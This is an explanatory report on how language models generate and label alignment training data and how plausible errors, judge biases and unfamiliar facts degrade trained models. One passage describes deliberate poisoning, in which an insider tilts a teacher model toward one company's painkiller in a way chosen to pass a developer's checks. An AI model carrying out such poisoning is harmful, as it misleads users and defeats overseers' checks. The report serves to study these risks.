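# Risks of synthetic data for AI alignment: plausible errors and deliberate bias

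## How language models write the data used to align them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this in pretraining, a first stage of training on an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. A model that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, usually responded to instructions with irrelevant and repetitive text when it had no further training. Developers therefore train these models further, and the part of that training meant to make a model helpful, honest and safe, rather than just capable, is called alignment training.

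Alignment training needs examples of good behaviour and judgements about which behaviour is better. People once supplied nearly all of both, but language models now supply much of the material. This material is called synthetic data, meaning training data that an AI model has written, labelled or edited, in whole or in part. Lambert uses a similarly broad definition in *Lecture 7* of his course on training after pretraining. The definition here is deliberately broad because a score from a model shapes the next model just as an essay does. Yet when Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed AI practitioners for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, several who had models grade other models' output did not at first think of the grades as data.

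### One record from start to finish

This invented example shows how language models usually produce alignment data. A developer wants an assistant that handles medical questions carefully, and has a model write the questions. In one, a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. The teacher (the model that generates the data) writes two answers. The first, two sentences long, warns that taking the drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding and tells the user to ask a pharmacist about an alternative. The second is longer, warmer and neatly laid out, but says the combination is fine if the user takes the tablets with food and a few hours apart. That advice is wrong because warfarin acts for days, so spacing the doses does not remove the danger. The wording contains no sign of the mistake. A judge model, which compares, scores or filters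 texts for the developer, then picks the longer answer. The developer now has a question, two answers and a label, none of which a person has read.

The student, meaning the model in training, can learn from this record by supervised fine-tuning. Here the developer takes the question and the chosen answer and adjusts the student until it gives that answer a high probability, piece by piece. Training a student on a teacher's outputs in this way goes by the name of distillation. The mathematics is short. For each answer, training minimises the sum of −log *p*(next piece | question, answer so far), where *p* is the student's probability. As Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, the matching book chapter, sets out, the average of this loss over a teacher's output equals

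H(*q*) + KL(*q* ‖ *p*),

where *q* is the teacher's distribution over possible texts. H(*q*) measures how unpredictable the teacher is, and the student cannot change it. KL(*q* ‖ *p*) measures how far the student's distribution lies from the teacher's, and it reaches zero only when the two match. Pharmacology appears nowhere in the expression. By this measure a perfect student would give the bad warfarin advice exactly as often as its teacher does.

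The label makes a second kind of training possible. Two answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one, form a preference pair. The developer uses many thousands of these pairs to train a preference model, which scores any answer, and then uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to push the student towards high-scoring answers. If people chose the labels, this is reinforcement learning from human feedback. If a model chose them, the labels are AI feedback, a term that also covers scores and critiques from a model. One bad label about warfarin does little harm, but a preference model learns whatever the winning answers have in common. If that is length and a reassuring tone, it can reward those traits even in answers to questions unrelated to warfarin.

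### Self-Instruct, Alpaca and Constitutional AI

The methods behind such a record date from 2022, when Wang and colleagues wanted instruction data with almost no human labour. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks by hand to start a pool. In each round, a program drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by humans and two from earlier rounds, and GPT-3 wrote similar ones. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and outputs for each new task. A filter admitted an instruction only if its word overlap with every existing one was below a threshold. It also removed unusually long or short instructions, outputs that repeated the input, and identical inputs with different outputs.

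The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on its own output raised its score on a benchmark of unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. An OpenAI model trained on human annotations and private user data scored 40.8.

Almost every test in that filter checks for variety or format. The closest to a test of truth is the one that discards contradictory outputs, but it would miss an error that GPT-3 made only once. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that a large share of the outputs were wrong. Wang and colleagues argued that most of the faulty examples still had the right format or were partly correct, and so could teach a model to follow instructions. The benchmark result supports this argument for instruction-following, but the argument is much weaker when the aim is honesty or medical safety.

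In Self-Instruct, one model served as both teacher and student. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) separated the two roles. The Stanford team used a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to generate 52,000 examples for less than $500, then fine-tuned a small Meta model on them for less than $100. Five of the authors compared student and teacher in a blind test, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to its teacher's 89. Alpaca also picked up its teacher's tendency to give short answers.

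Alpaca was less reliable on facts. It named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city had lost that status in 1974. The team thought such hallucinations (fluent, confident statements that are false or made up) were common in Alpaca even compared with its teacher. They did not establish whether the Tanzania error came from the generated examples or was already in Meta's model. Either way, when readers rate a student and its teacher about equally, that is poor evidence that the two are equally reliable.

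Alpaca's examples taught a model to do as it was told. A few months earlier, researchers at the AI company Anthropic had used generated data to teach a model what to refuse, and how. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. People wrote sets of 16 short principles, a "constitution", and a few worked examples. The training then ran in two stages:

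1. A model that had learned only to be helpful answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. A program picked a principle at random, and the model criticised its own answer in that light and rewrote it, four times over for each prompt. The team fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a model had written the other 140,335.
2. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. A feedback model read both, together with a randomly drawn principle, and chose the less harmful one. The label recorded how probable the feedback model found each option, so a close call stayed a close call.

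The second stage yielded 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons about harm. The team combined them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a preference model on the mixture, and used that model for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm.

Bai and colleagues found that the critiques often contained inaccurate or overstated criticisms, although the rewritten answers were generally less harmful than the originals. For the largest models, leaving out the critique made no noticeable difference. So a process for generating data can improve a model's behavior even when some of its intermediate steps are wrong. But the same model writes and critiques the answer, and it can catch a mistake like the one in the warfarin answer only if it has learned about the interaction.

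A more recent approach uses generated text that is not in question-and-answer form. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes training Anthropic's Claude models on documents about the company's current constitution and on fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. A model writes both, and the student model is trained on them in much the same way as on its pretraining text.

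The same work describes in unusual detail how developers now build conversational examples. Claude drafts a question from a user facing an ethical dilemma, then reviews and improves the question. It writes an answer under an added system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that encourages replies in line with the constitution. Finally, Claude rereads the whole exchange beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites the answer. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this last rewrite, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of test scenarios, about nineteen times the rate with the full process. Small choices in how the data is generated can therefore greatly affect the trained model. In related experiments, the team removed the added instructions before training, so the finished examples did not contain the text that had shaped them. This practice is common and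 helped here, but it means that reading a dataset will not reveal everything that went into it.

### How far the practice has spread

By 2026, generated data enters at every one of these points. In January, Anthropic wrote that Claude uses the constitution to produce explanatory material, conversations, responses and rankings of responses, all of which can be used to train later versions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls synthetic data a core component of alignment work. The datasets have also grown. Lambert puts Alpaca at roughly 10 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), Tülu 3 (an open dataset from 2024) at about 500 million, and OpenThoughts 3 (a 2025 collection for training models to reason) at about 10 billion.

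Lambert judges that generated text has largely replaced human writing for example answers, because strong models now write better answers than most people can at the scale required. The picture is more mixed for preference labels. Academic studies find AI labels about as good as human ones, but the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Some of the research he cites favours having people label the hard cases and a model label the rest.

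Developers use models to label preference data largely because they cost less than people. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs from $1 to more than $10, and an AI label less than a cent. At those rates, labeling the 182,831 comparisons about harm in Constitutional AI would cost from about $183,000 to more than $1.8 million with people, and under $2,000 with a model.

The practitioners Kapania and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2024 gave other reasons for using synthetic data. It let one of them produce expert-level mathematics and science data without recruiting mathematicians or scientists. Another said that real customers' feedback must be deleted after 30 days, while synthetic feedback can be kept. Several liked the control synthetic data seemed to offer over what went into a dataset, though in practice they often struggled to get what they had asked for. The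 study covered 29 people at 14 organisations in the United States, so it is better evidence of the variety of uses than of their share in any developer's training data.

### Noise, bias and tilt

Synthetic preference labels are cheaper than human ones, but they fail in different ways, so the choice between them doesn't depend on price alone. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from early debates on the subject: human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. Noise means random errors, and bias means errors that consistently lean in one direction.

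Collecting more labels reduces random error but not bias. If a developer averages *n* independent labels, the expected squared error is bias² + variance/*n*, and only the second term shrinks as *n* grows. Suppose each human rater has a 30% chance of preferring the wrong answer to a question about warfarin, independently of the others. A majority of eleven raters will then be wrong only about 8% of the time. But if the wrong answer is longer and more reassuring, a judge model that consistently prefers such answers will choose it the first time and very probably the eleventh. This consistency may be mistaken for quality, since agreement between repeated labels is a common sign of careful work.

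Human feedback is "low bias" only in relative terms, though. Bai and colleagues' earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, which they attributed to crowdworkers rewarding evasive replies. People who share instructions, or who like being agreed with, also tend to err in the same direction. The rule also doesn't specify the size of either error, which depends on the judge and the subject. It is best read as a warning that collecting more labels from an AI judge won't remove that judge's bias.

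In *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2024) warned that misuse of synthetic data might spread misinformation. They chiefly had in mind misinformation aimed at the public, through impersonation and political manipulation, rather than at another model's training set. They also warned that using synthetic data in alignment might create ambiguity, because generated text may miss the nuances of human values and leave developers unsure what a model has learned. Their discussion of alignment groups biased, ungrounded and unrepresentative data together. The warnings were sound, but they are too general for a developer to know what to check, because these failures need different checks.

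False content is the simplest kind of error in synthetic data. For example, if an answer includes the claim that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, a reviewer can disprove it by asking a pharmacist or checking a reliable reference. The reviewer needs to examine only that record to find the error.

Unintended bias shows up in the pattern across records. Every answer in a medical dataset might be accurate, yet the dataset as a whole could be too reassuring because the judge favoured a soothing tone. Constitutional AI produced a mild case. When the team trained the assistant for too long, it answered most hostile prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", which contain no factual errors.

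Someone may deliberately bias the data to make the student model favor a particular view or product. For example, an insider or a supplier might make the teacher model describe one company's painkiller slightly more favorably whenever several would work, while keeping each answer medically correct. The resulting data could look much like data with an accidental bias, but the person responsible can find out which checks the developer runs and choose a bias that passes them.

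## How plausible errors get into generated answers and preference labels

False statements can end up in a dataset without anyone tampering with it. In the invented warfarin record, the teacher model wrote a false sentence about spacing the tablets, and the judge model then chose the answer that contained it. The teacher's error comes from how a language model produces text, and the judge's from what a judge model rewards.

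### Why a teacher writes fluent falsehoods

A teacher model writes by sampling one token at a time from a probability distribution. Suppose that when its answer reaches the two drugs, the model assigns an 85% probability to wording that leads to the right advice and 15% to wording that leads to the wrong advice. It will then give the wrong advice in about 150 of 1,000 drafts. Those drafts will sound as confident as the others, because sampling doesn't add any sign of doubt when it selects the less likely wording.

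Developers can sharpen the distribution by lowering a setting called temperature. A temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025), a study of fine-tuning on text from several models, used data generated at a temperature of 0.7, which would cut the 15% to about 8%. At a temperature near zero, a teacher almost always chooses the most likely wording. Its answers then lose the variety that developers want, and when the most likely wording is false, it writes the falsehood almost every time.

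Training can produce such misplaced probabilities even from text that contains no errors, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, showed. Their argument compares writing with a simpler task, telling valid texts from errors. Divide all plausible texts into a valid set *V* and an error set *E*. Make up a test that is half valid texts and half random errors, and count the model as accepting a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|*E*|. Then

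error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ,

where |*V*| and |*E*| are the sizes of the two sets and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that is usually small after pretraining. Birthdays are a good example. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny. No pattern lets a model work out a date it has never seen, so it does badly on the test and must also write many wrong dates. A related result ties the error rate to rare facts: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

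The warning about warfarin and ibuprofen appears on many web pages, so a teacher model has probably learned it, but an interaction between two rarely prescribed drugs may appear on only one. This suggests that errors should be most common in the obscure parts of a subject, where a reviewer is least likely to notice them.

These bounds apply to models that have only been pretrained. A teacher has had further training and may have a search tool, and a model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a stronger result, a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. The proof does not establish how often models err on ordinary medical questions. *SHS* also cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, so a teacher could in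 principle decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong.

A teacher can also give outdated facts. Its built-in knowledge stops at the date when developers collected its training text, so if a medical body later revises its advice, the teacher will keep giving the old version. It can do so even when the revision came before that date, because years of web pages repeat the old advice and only a few months of pages correct it. Alpaca's wrong capital for Tanzania could have arisen this way.

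The last cause is that a model asked for an answer may guess when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They attribute such guessing to the way most benchmarks award points. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and a blank earn nothing, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so any chance of being right makes guessing better than leaving a blank. If a wrong answer loses *c* points, guessing is better only when *p* is above *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 75% for a penalty of three points. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks rescored so that they stop penalising "I don't know". Data generation adds to the pressure to guess, since a developer who has ordered 50,000 answers has little use for 5,000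 blanks, even though some of those blanks would be the best answers available in a dataset meant to train honesty.

### Choosing what to ask

The inputs in a dataset can also be skewed before the teacher answers any of them. Wang and colleagues found in Self-Instruct that when GPT-3 wrote the input for a classification task before the answer, the inputs leaned towards one label. For tasks about detecting grammatical errors, it usually wrote grammatical sentences, so the student would see few errors even if every label was right. For classification tasks, the team therefore had GPT-3 choose a label first and then write an input to fit it.

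Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Study Reconsidered*, measured this kind of selection in data that models wrote from a machine-learning paper, a set of long clinical documents and a set of research papers. The models read excerpts, wrote questions and other requests about them, and answered from the same text. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, then marked the passages that supported each item.

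The questions eventually covered between 75% and 94% of the text, but most of that coverage came early, and later questions mainly returned to passages that already had several. Varying the prompt helped less than one might expect. The team used five kinds of prompt, including factual questions, summaries and creative tasks, and compared the passages each kind drew on. On a scale where 1 means identical passages, the average overlap was 0.55 to 0.68 for the machine-learning paper and about 0.39 to 0.46 for the other two collections.

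Passages attracted questions partly because of their layout, such as headings, lists, citations and dense blocks of numbers. When the team added a line above a plain paragraph to mark it as important, without changing the paragraph itself, the share of questions that drew on it rose from 25.2% to 36.3%. A teacher working from a drug leaflet might likewise ask ten questions about the boxed warning and none about the plain sentence on how long warfarin stays active, which the bad answer got wrong.

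Leftover formatting had a much larger effect. The team scattered fragments of web-page code through the documents, like those left behind by careless cleaning. Averaged over six models from three families, 85% of the questions on the machine-learning paper were then about the fragments, as were 53% on the clinical documents and 62% on the research papers. Larger models made this mistake too. Assigning each question a particular sentence in advance reduced the figures to 53%, 17% and 18%, but questions written this way may miss facts spread over several sentences. When answering, models also often followed passages in the source that were worded like instructions. Removing those passages beforehand prevented most of this.

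Some questions had no basis in the text. On the machine-learning paper, these made up 13.3% of the questions from a small model (Qwen3-4B) and 11.8% of those from Qwen3-32B. On the clinical documents the shares were 10.2% and 2.9%, and on the research papers both were 1% or less. Qwen3-32B was judging its own questions in half of these comparisons, so its lower rates deserve some caution.

### Measured error rates

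Published error rates for generated data range from almost nothing to nearly half, largely because researchers counted different things. For Self-Instruct, one author read 200 generated instructions, each with one example, and judged 92% of the instructions to be valid tasks, 79% of the inputs to be appropriate and 58% of the outputs to be correct and acceptable. All three parts were sound in 54% of cases. The 58% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, and there was no second reader. It also doesn't measure factual accuracy alone, since an output could fail by not doing the task. The data came from GPT-3, which few developers would choose as a teacher now, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

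Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a later and much larger count in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*. They trained a fairly small model (3 billion parameters) to read one web document and write a related one, then used its output as extra pretraining text. They built one version of the generator from 10 billion tokens of real text and another from 50 billion. A judge model then sorted 10,000 documents from each source. The last column is calculated here from the other three and excludes documents with nothing to check, such as diaries and opinion pieces.

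| Source of text | Nothing to check | No error found | Error found | Errors among checkable documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 31.44% | 66.74% | 1.81% | 2.6% |
| Generated, smaller scale | 34.43% | 50.47% | 15.09% | 23.0% |
| Generated, larger scale | 31.91% | 59.43% | 8.65% | 12.7% |

The errors look like ordinary writing. In one generated sports story, the footballer Cesc Fàbregas was about to move from Chelsea to Arsenal. At the time, he had actually left Arsenal for Barcelona.

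The judge was given only the document, with nothing to check it against, so its verdict depended on the judge's prior knowledge. If *e* is the true share of documents with errors, *s* the share of those that the judge catches and *f* its false alarm rate, the judge will report a rate of *es* + (1 − *e*)*f*. The rate of flags in the real text puts a rough limit on *f*. Even if all those flags were false alarms, a similar rate in the generated text would explain less than two of the fifteen points. So the finding that generated documents contained more errors than real ones, and that the larger scale reduced them, looks solid, provided that the judge treats both kinds of text alike.

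The absolute level is much less certain, because nobody knows *s*. A judge that caught half of the faulty documents would report about 15% when the true rate was 30%. It would tend to miss the plausible errors, since a judge trained on similar text may well have learned the same falsehoods. The judge can also produce false positives. One generated document placed the owner of the glue brand UHU in the Netherlands. Yang and colleagues' list of detected errors gives the correction that UHU is based in Germany, which does not contradict the statement about its owner. The count also does not distinguish a document with one error from a document with ten.

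These figures describe a small generator writing freely. A teacher that works from a source text should do better. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) describes a method in which GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger OpenAI model, writes about the people, things and ideas in a set of books and articles. The researchers read a few of the books, checked some of the generated text against them and found nothing false. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford dissertation by one of the researchers, reports a more careful count of the same kind of data. The researchers labelled 150 random sentences, about half of which were matters of interpretation. The source supported 94.4% of the remaining 70 or so, with a 95% interval from 88.9% to 98.6%.

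That leaves about four unsupported sentences, which a casual reader could easily miss. The labellers had also helped design the method. They checked sentences against the source, so a sentence that repeated an error in the source would pass. Yang also warns that the articles were fairly simple and that a model might invent more when writing about a difficult research paper.

### From a false claim to a faulty answer

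A low error rate per claim can produce a much higher error rate per answer. Suppose each answer makes 20 claims, and each claim has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that an answer has no errors is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so about 18% of answers contain at least one false claim. In a dataset of 52,000 answers, roughly the size of Alpaca's, that is about 9,500 answers. To keep the share of faulty answers to 1%, the developer would need a false-claim rate of about 0.05%.

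This illustration does not describe those early datasets, because Self-Instruct's outputs averaged only 19 words, too short for 20 claims. Newer generated answers are longer. Schaffelder and Gatt had twelve models answer questions that people had also answered, and the models' answers were on average three times as long. At the same 1% rate, an answer with seven claims has about a 7% chance of containing an error, compared with about 18% for one with 20 claims, so length alone can more than double the share of faulty answers.

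The share of answers containing an unsupported claim is sensitive to the error rate per claim. If 5.6% of claims lacked support, the rate from Yang's sentence count, 68% of 20-claim answers would contain at least one such claim. Across Yang's interval, that figure runs from about 25% to 90%. These calculations assume that errors are independent, but errors often cluster because a teacher that gets a drug's mechanism wrong will draw several wrong conclusions from it. Clustering leaves the total number of false claims unchanged but concentrates them in fewer answers, so each faulty answer contains more errors on average.

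### What judge models reward besides truth

A judge model that cannot identify a claim as false must judge the answer by its length, layout, tone and how familiar its wording is. In the warfarin record, length, layout and tone all favoured the wrong answer.

The largest recent test of judges covers 21 models and about 541,000 judgements from March and April 2026. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, first compared the judges with human experts on MT-Bench, a standard set of paired answers to general questions. Setting aside pairs that the experts called a tie, judges agreed with them 79% to 85% of the time. Two raters who guessed would also agree fairly often, so the team calculated Cohen's kappa as well:

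κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51. Norman and colleagues take the gap between raw agreement and kappa as a sign that raw agreement overstates judges' performance. They are right about the direction, but correcting for chance alone would turn 85% agreement on an evenly balanced two-way choice into a kappa of 0.70. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the percentage leaves out.

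Experts also disagree among themselves about which answer is better, so a mismatch on MT-Bench is not always the judge's mistake. JudgeBench, a second benchmark in the same study, is a more useful test for factual data because each of its 350 pairs has one objectively correct answer. The best judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, picked the correct answer 96% of the time and the worst did so 65% of the time, while guessing would give about 50%. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth of 21 on JudgeBench, so a developer who chose it for its agreement with human preferences would have got a poor judge of correctness.

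Length bias is the best-known flaw in judges, and the recent measurements seem to conflict. Earlier research, which *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews, found that preference models can learn to score longer answers higher even when the added text is no help, and that GPT-4 leaned the same way as a judge. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found a clear preference for length in three of five. All five also appear in Norman and colleagues' test:

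| Judge | Norman and colleagues: correlation of length with verdict | Soumik: preference for the longer answer | Soumik: preference for formatted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The two studies measured length bias differently. Norman and colleagues looked for an overall correlation in existing pairs of answers, which differ in quality as well as length. Soumik expanded each of 50 answers to nearly three times its length and counted any preference as bias, assuming a fair judge would call a tie. His score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. His test isolates length better, but the scores are rough because there were so few pairs, and an expanded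 answer may have gained some information. In a separate set, where the shorter answer had been cut off, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. The safest reading is that length bias persists but depends heavily on the judge.

Formatting had a larger effect on most of these judges. Soumik gave them the same content as plain prose and with markdown formatting, such as headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version. To check whether formatting simply made the answers easier to read, he had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for those four judges.

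Less research has measured how an answer's confidence affects its preference label. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that preference models learn human raters' preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, and that using another model as the judge makes this worse. Such a judge puts an answer like "ask a pharmacist" at a disadvantage, even when it is the only safe advice.

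Familiar wording can also influence a model that judges answers. A model's perplexity on a text is the exponential of its average loss per token, and roughly measures how many equally likely continuations the model was choosing among. Schaffelder and Gatt measured it for two Llama models. The median was 1.2 to 1.3 on each model's own answers, 2.1 to 2.6 on other models' answers and 5.4 to 7.0 on human ones. They cite earlier work by Wataoka and colleagues, which found that judges tend to favour text on which their perplexity is low. This would help explain self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output. It would also put an expert's unusual phrasing at a disadvantage against a stock sentence about taking tablets with food.

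Self-preference varies, however. When Soumik had judge models compare answers from Gemini and Claude, the judges did not consistently favor answers from their own model family. Schaffelder and Gatt found that fine-tuning a model reduced its self-preference, most with human-written data and least with data from a single model.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that, across several models and benchmarks, judges also favour students whose training data came from a related model. The data generator and the judge might be the same model, one might descend from the other, or both might belong to one family. The paper describes this bias as harder to detect than earlier ones, which makes sense because the student is a separate model with its own name. A developer who buys access to a single family of models might naturally use it for both writing and judging. The student's scores then rise partly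 because it has learned to write like the judge.

### Why consistent label errors do not average out

Repeating a judgement does not expose a judge model's biases. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave nearly the same verdicts when given the same pairs of answers again, with reliability scores above 0.95. Yet both favoured answers in a particular position. When every pair was presented in both orders, Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time.

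The effect of these label errors on a preference model depends on where they fall. A common method gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that answer A beats answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). Suppose one judge picks the wrong answer at random in 30% of pairs. The better answer still wins 70% of the time in every kind of pair, so with enough data its score comes out higher, by about 0.85. Suppose a second judge always picks the wrong answer when that answer is longer and more reassuring, which happens in 10% of pairs, and is right in all the others. Its labels are 90% correct, but the wrong answer always wins in that tenth of the data, so more data only strengthens the model's preference for it. A developer who compared the two sets of labels by overall accuracy would choose the second set, which would train the student to give the bad warfarin advice.

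Adding more judges helps only if they err on different records. In a panel of Soumik's judges, length biases might cancel out, since Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards shorter answers. A vote among the same models would preserve their formatting bias, because judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta all shared it. The best judging method Soumik tested showed each pair in both orders, had the judge reason step by step and score five qualities, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts differed. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human labels by 11.5 points, and the highest agreement any judge reached was 71%, with ties included. Showing both orders cancels a preference for the first answer, but not a preference for longer answers.

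## What wrong and unfamiliar answers do to a model's knowledge

A student that trains on the bad warfarin advice may learn to repeat it. True answers can also make a student less accurate if they contain facts it did not already know. As the student learns the new facts, it starts to get some questions wrong that it used to answer correctly. Removing every false sentence from a dataset would not prevent this loss of accuracy.

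### True facts that the student did not know

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of unfamiliar facts. They mainly used Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, and short questions built from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in. They asked the model each question 20 times, each time after a different random set of three worked examples. They counted a fact as known if the model was right every time and as unknown if it was never right, and set aside the rest.

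The training set had 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, all with true answers. The team kept other known facts out of training, so that a fall in accuracy on them would measure damage to the model's existing knowledge.

In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93%. Then it began to learn the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell to 78%. When the team repeated the training without the unknown facts, held-out accuracy finished at 95.8%, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the fall. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, finished 11 to 12 points lower when trained with the unknown facts than without them.

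Accuracy fell more on facts that a model had recalled less reliably. On questions that the two larger models had answered correctly only some of the time, it fell by 18 to 19 points. Training only on familiar facts also reduced accuracy, at least in the small model. On facts that model could barely recall, accuracy dropped from about 15% to 5% or less, compared with about 14% after the mixed training.

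### Why learning one fact damages another

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. Training might teach the model to answer every question, even when it doesn't know the answer. The model might have limited room, so new facts push out old ones. Or new facts might interfere with stored facts about similar things.

To separate these explanations, they invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. The model learned both kinds perfectly. After a million invented facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the name-like places and by no more than 4 with the codes. If the cause were limited capacity or a habit of always answering, accuracy should have fallen by similar amounts in both cases.

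The team also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of an invented name with pieces from the codes. With 10,000 facts of each kind, the loss was 2.1 points for codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for the intermediate names, and 10.3 for the fully name-like ones. Before the model was trained on these facts, the more name-like a name was, the more closely the model's internal representation of it resembled those of real cities.

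A simple model of memory explains the pattern. Suppose the network stores each fact by linking a vector *k* for its subject to a vector *u* for its answer. One training step on a new subject *j* with answer *a* then changes the score of any answer *y* for an old subject *h* by

η · ⟨*u*y, *u*a − ū⟩ · ⟨*k*j, *k*h⟩,

where η is the size of the training step, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. The last factor is the overlap between the subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar vectors. The model forgets Milan's country when the score for Greece overtakes the score for Italy. A fact with a narrow lead is easier to overturn, which fits the larger losses on half-known facts. Kaplan and colleagues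 offer this as a qualitative account that predicts which facts are most at risk, and it does not give exact rates.

The places in the experiment were invented, so it is also evidence about false data. A student that learns an unfamiliar falsehood may also lose true facts about similar subjects. Drug names share many of their parts, so errors about an obscure blood thinner might make a model less accurate about warfarin, though the study did not test drug names.

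### Two remedies and a test on Alpaca

The first remedy is self-distillation, in which the teacher is an earlier copy of the student itself. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts for one pass, saved a frozen copy, and then trained on the full mixture with a penalty:

loss = ordinary training loss + λ · KL(frozen copy ‖ student).

The KL term penalises drift from the frozen copy, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The student can still learn that Bergadena is in Greece, but any wider shift of probability towards Greece increases the penalty.

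The second remedy is to train only part of the network. Attention layers move information between positions in a text, while feed-forward layers hold much of a model's factual knowledge. Training only the attention layers let the small model learn the question format but almost none of the new facts. This suits alignment training meant to change how a model answers without adding to what it knows.

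| Training method (Qwen 2.5 1.5B) | New facts learned | Held-out known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA, best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known facts only, no new facts | – | 95.8% |

LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed, gave only modest protection, as did a penalty on changes to the weights. In the experiment with invented places, limiting the self-distillation penalty to the 76 most probable tokens at each position worked almost as well as the full version, while using 76 random tokens gave no protection. The benefit seems to come from preserving the model's ranking of plausible answers.

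Kaplan and colleagues report a drop of about 2 points with self-distillation, measured from the 93% peak. The drop is about 5 points when measured against the model that saw no new facts, though the two larger models came within 2 to 3 points of that control. The evidence for attention-only training is less settled. They state in an appendix that limiting training to the attention block was not enough and that only one part of the block could safely change. This conflicts with the result in the table and may apply only to the larger models.

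The team then tried both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the instruction dataset described earlier, whose answers contain facts only incidentally. Accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 below with self-distillation and 0.9 below with attention-only training. A judge model rated the model's answers above reference answers about 39% of the time before training, compared with 50.5% after standard fine-tuning, 52.3% after self-distillation and 47.2% after attention-only training.

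This test used only 229 factual questions, so each one is worth 0.4 points. All three drops are measured from the best score in any run, 86.9%, which standard fine-tuning reached after three passes. Compared with the model before training, standard fine-tuning lost 2.6 points, or about six questions. The result supports the remedies, but it also suggests stopping two passes earlier would have avoided most of the damage.

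### How a student answers when it does not know

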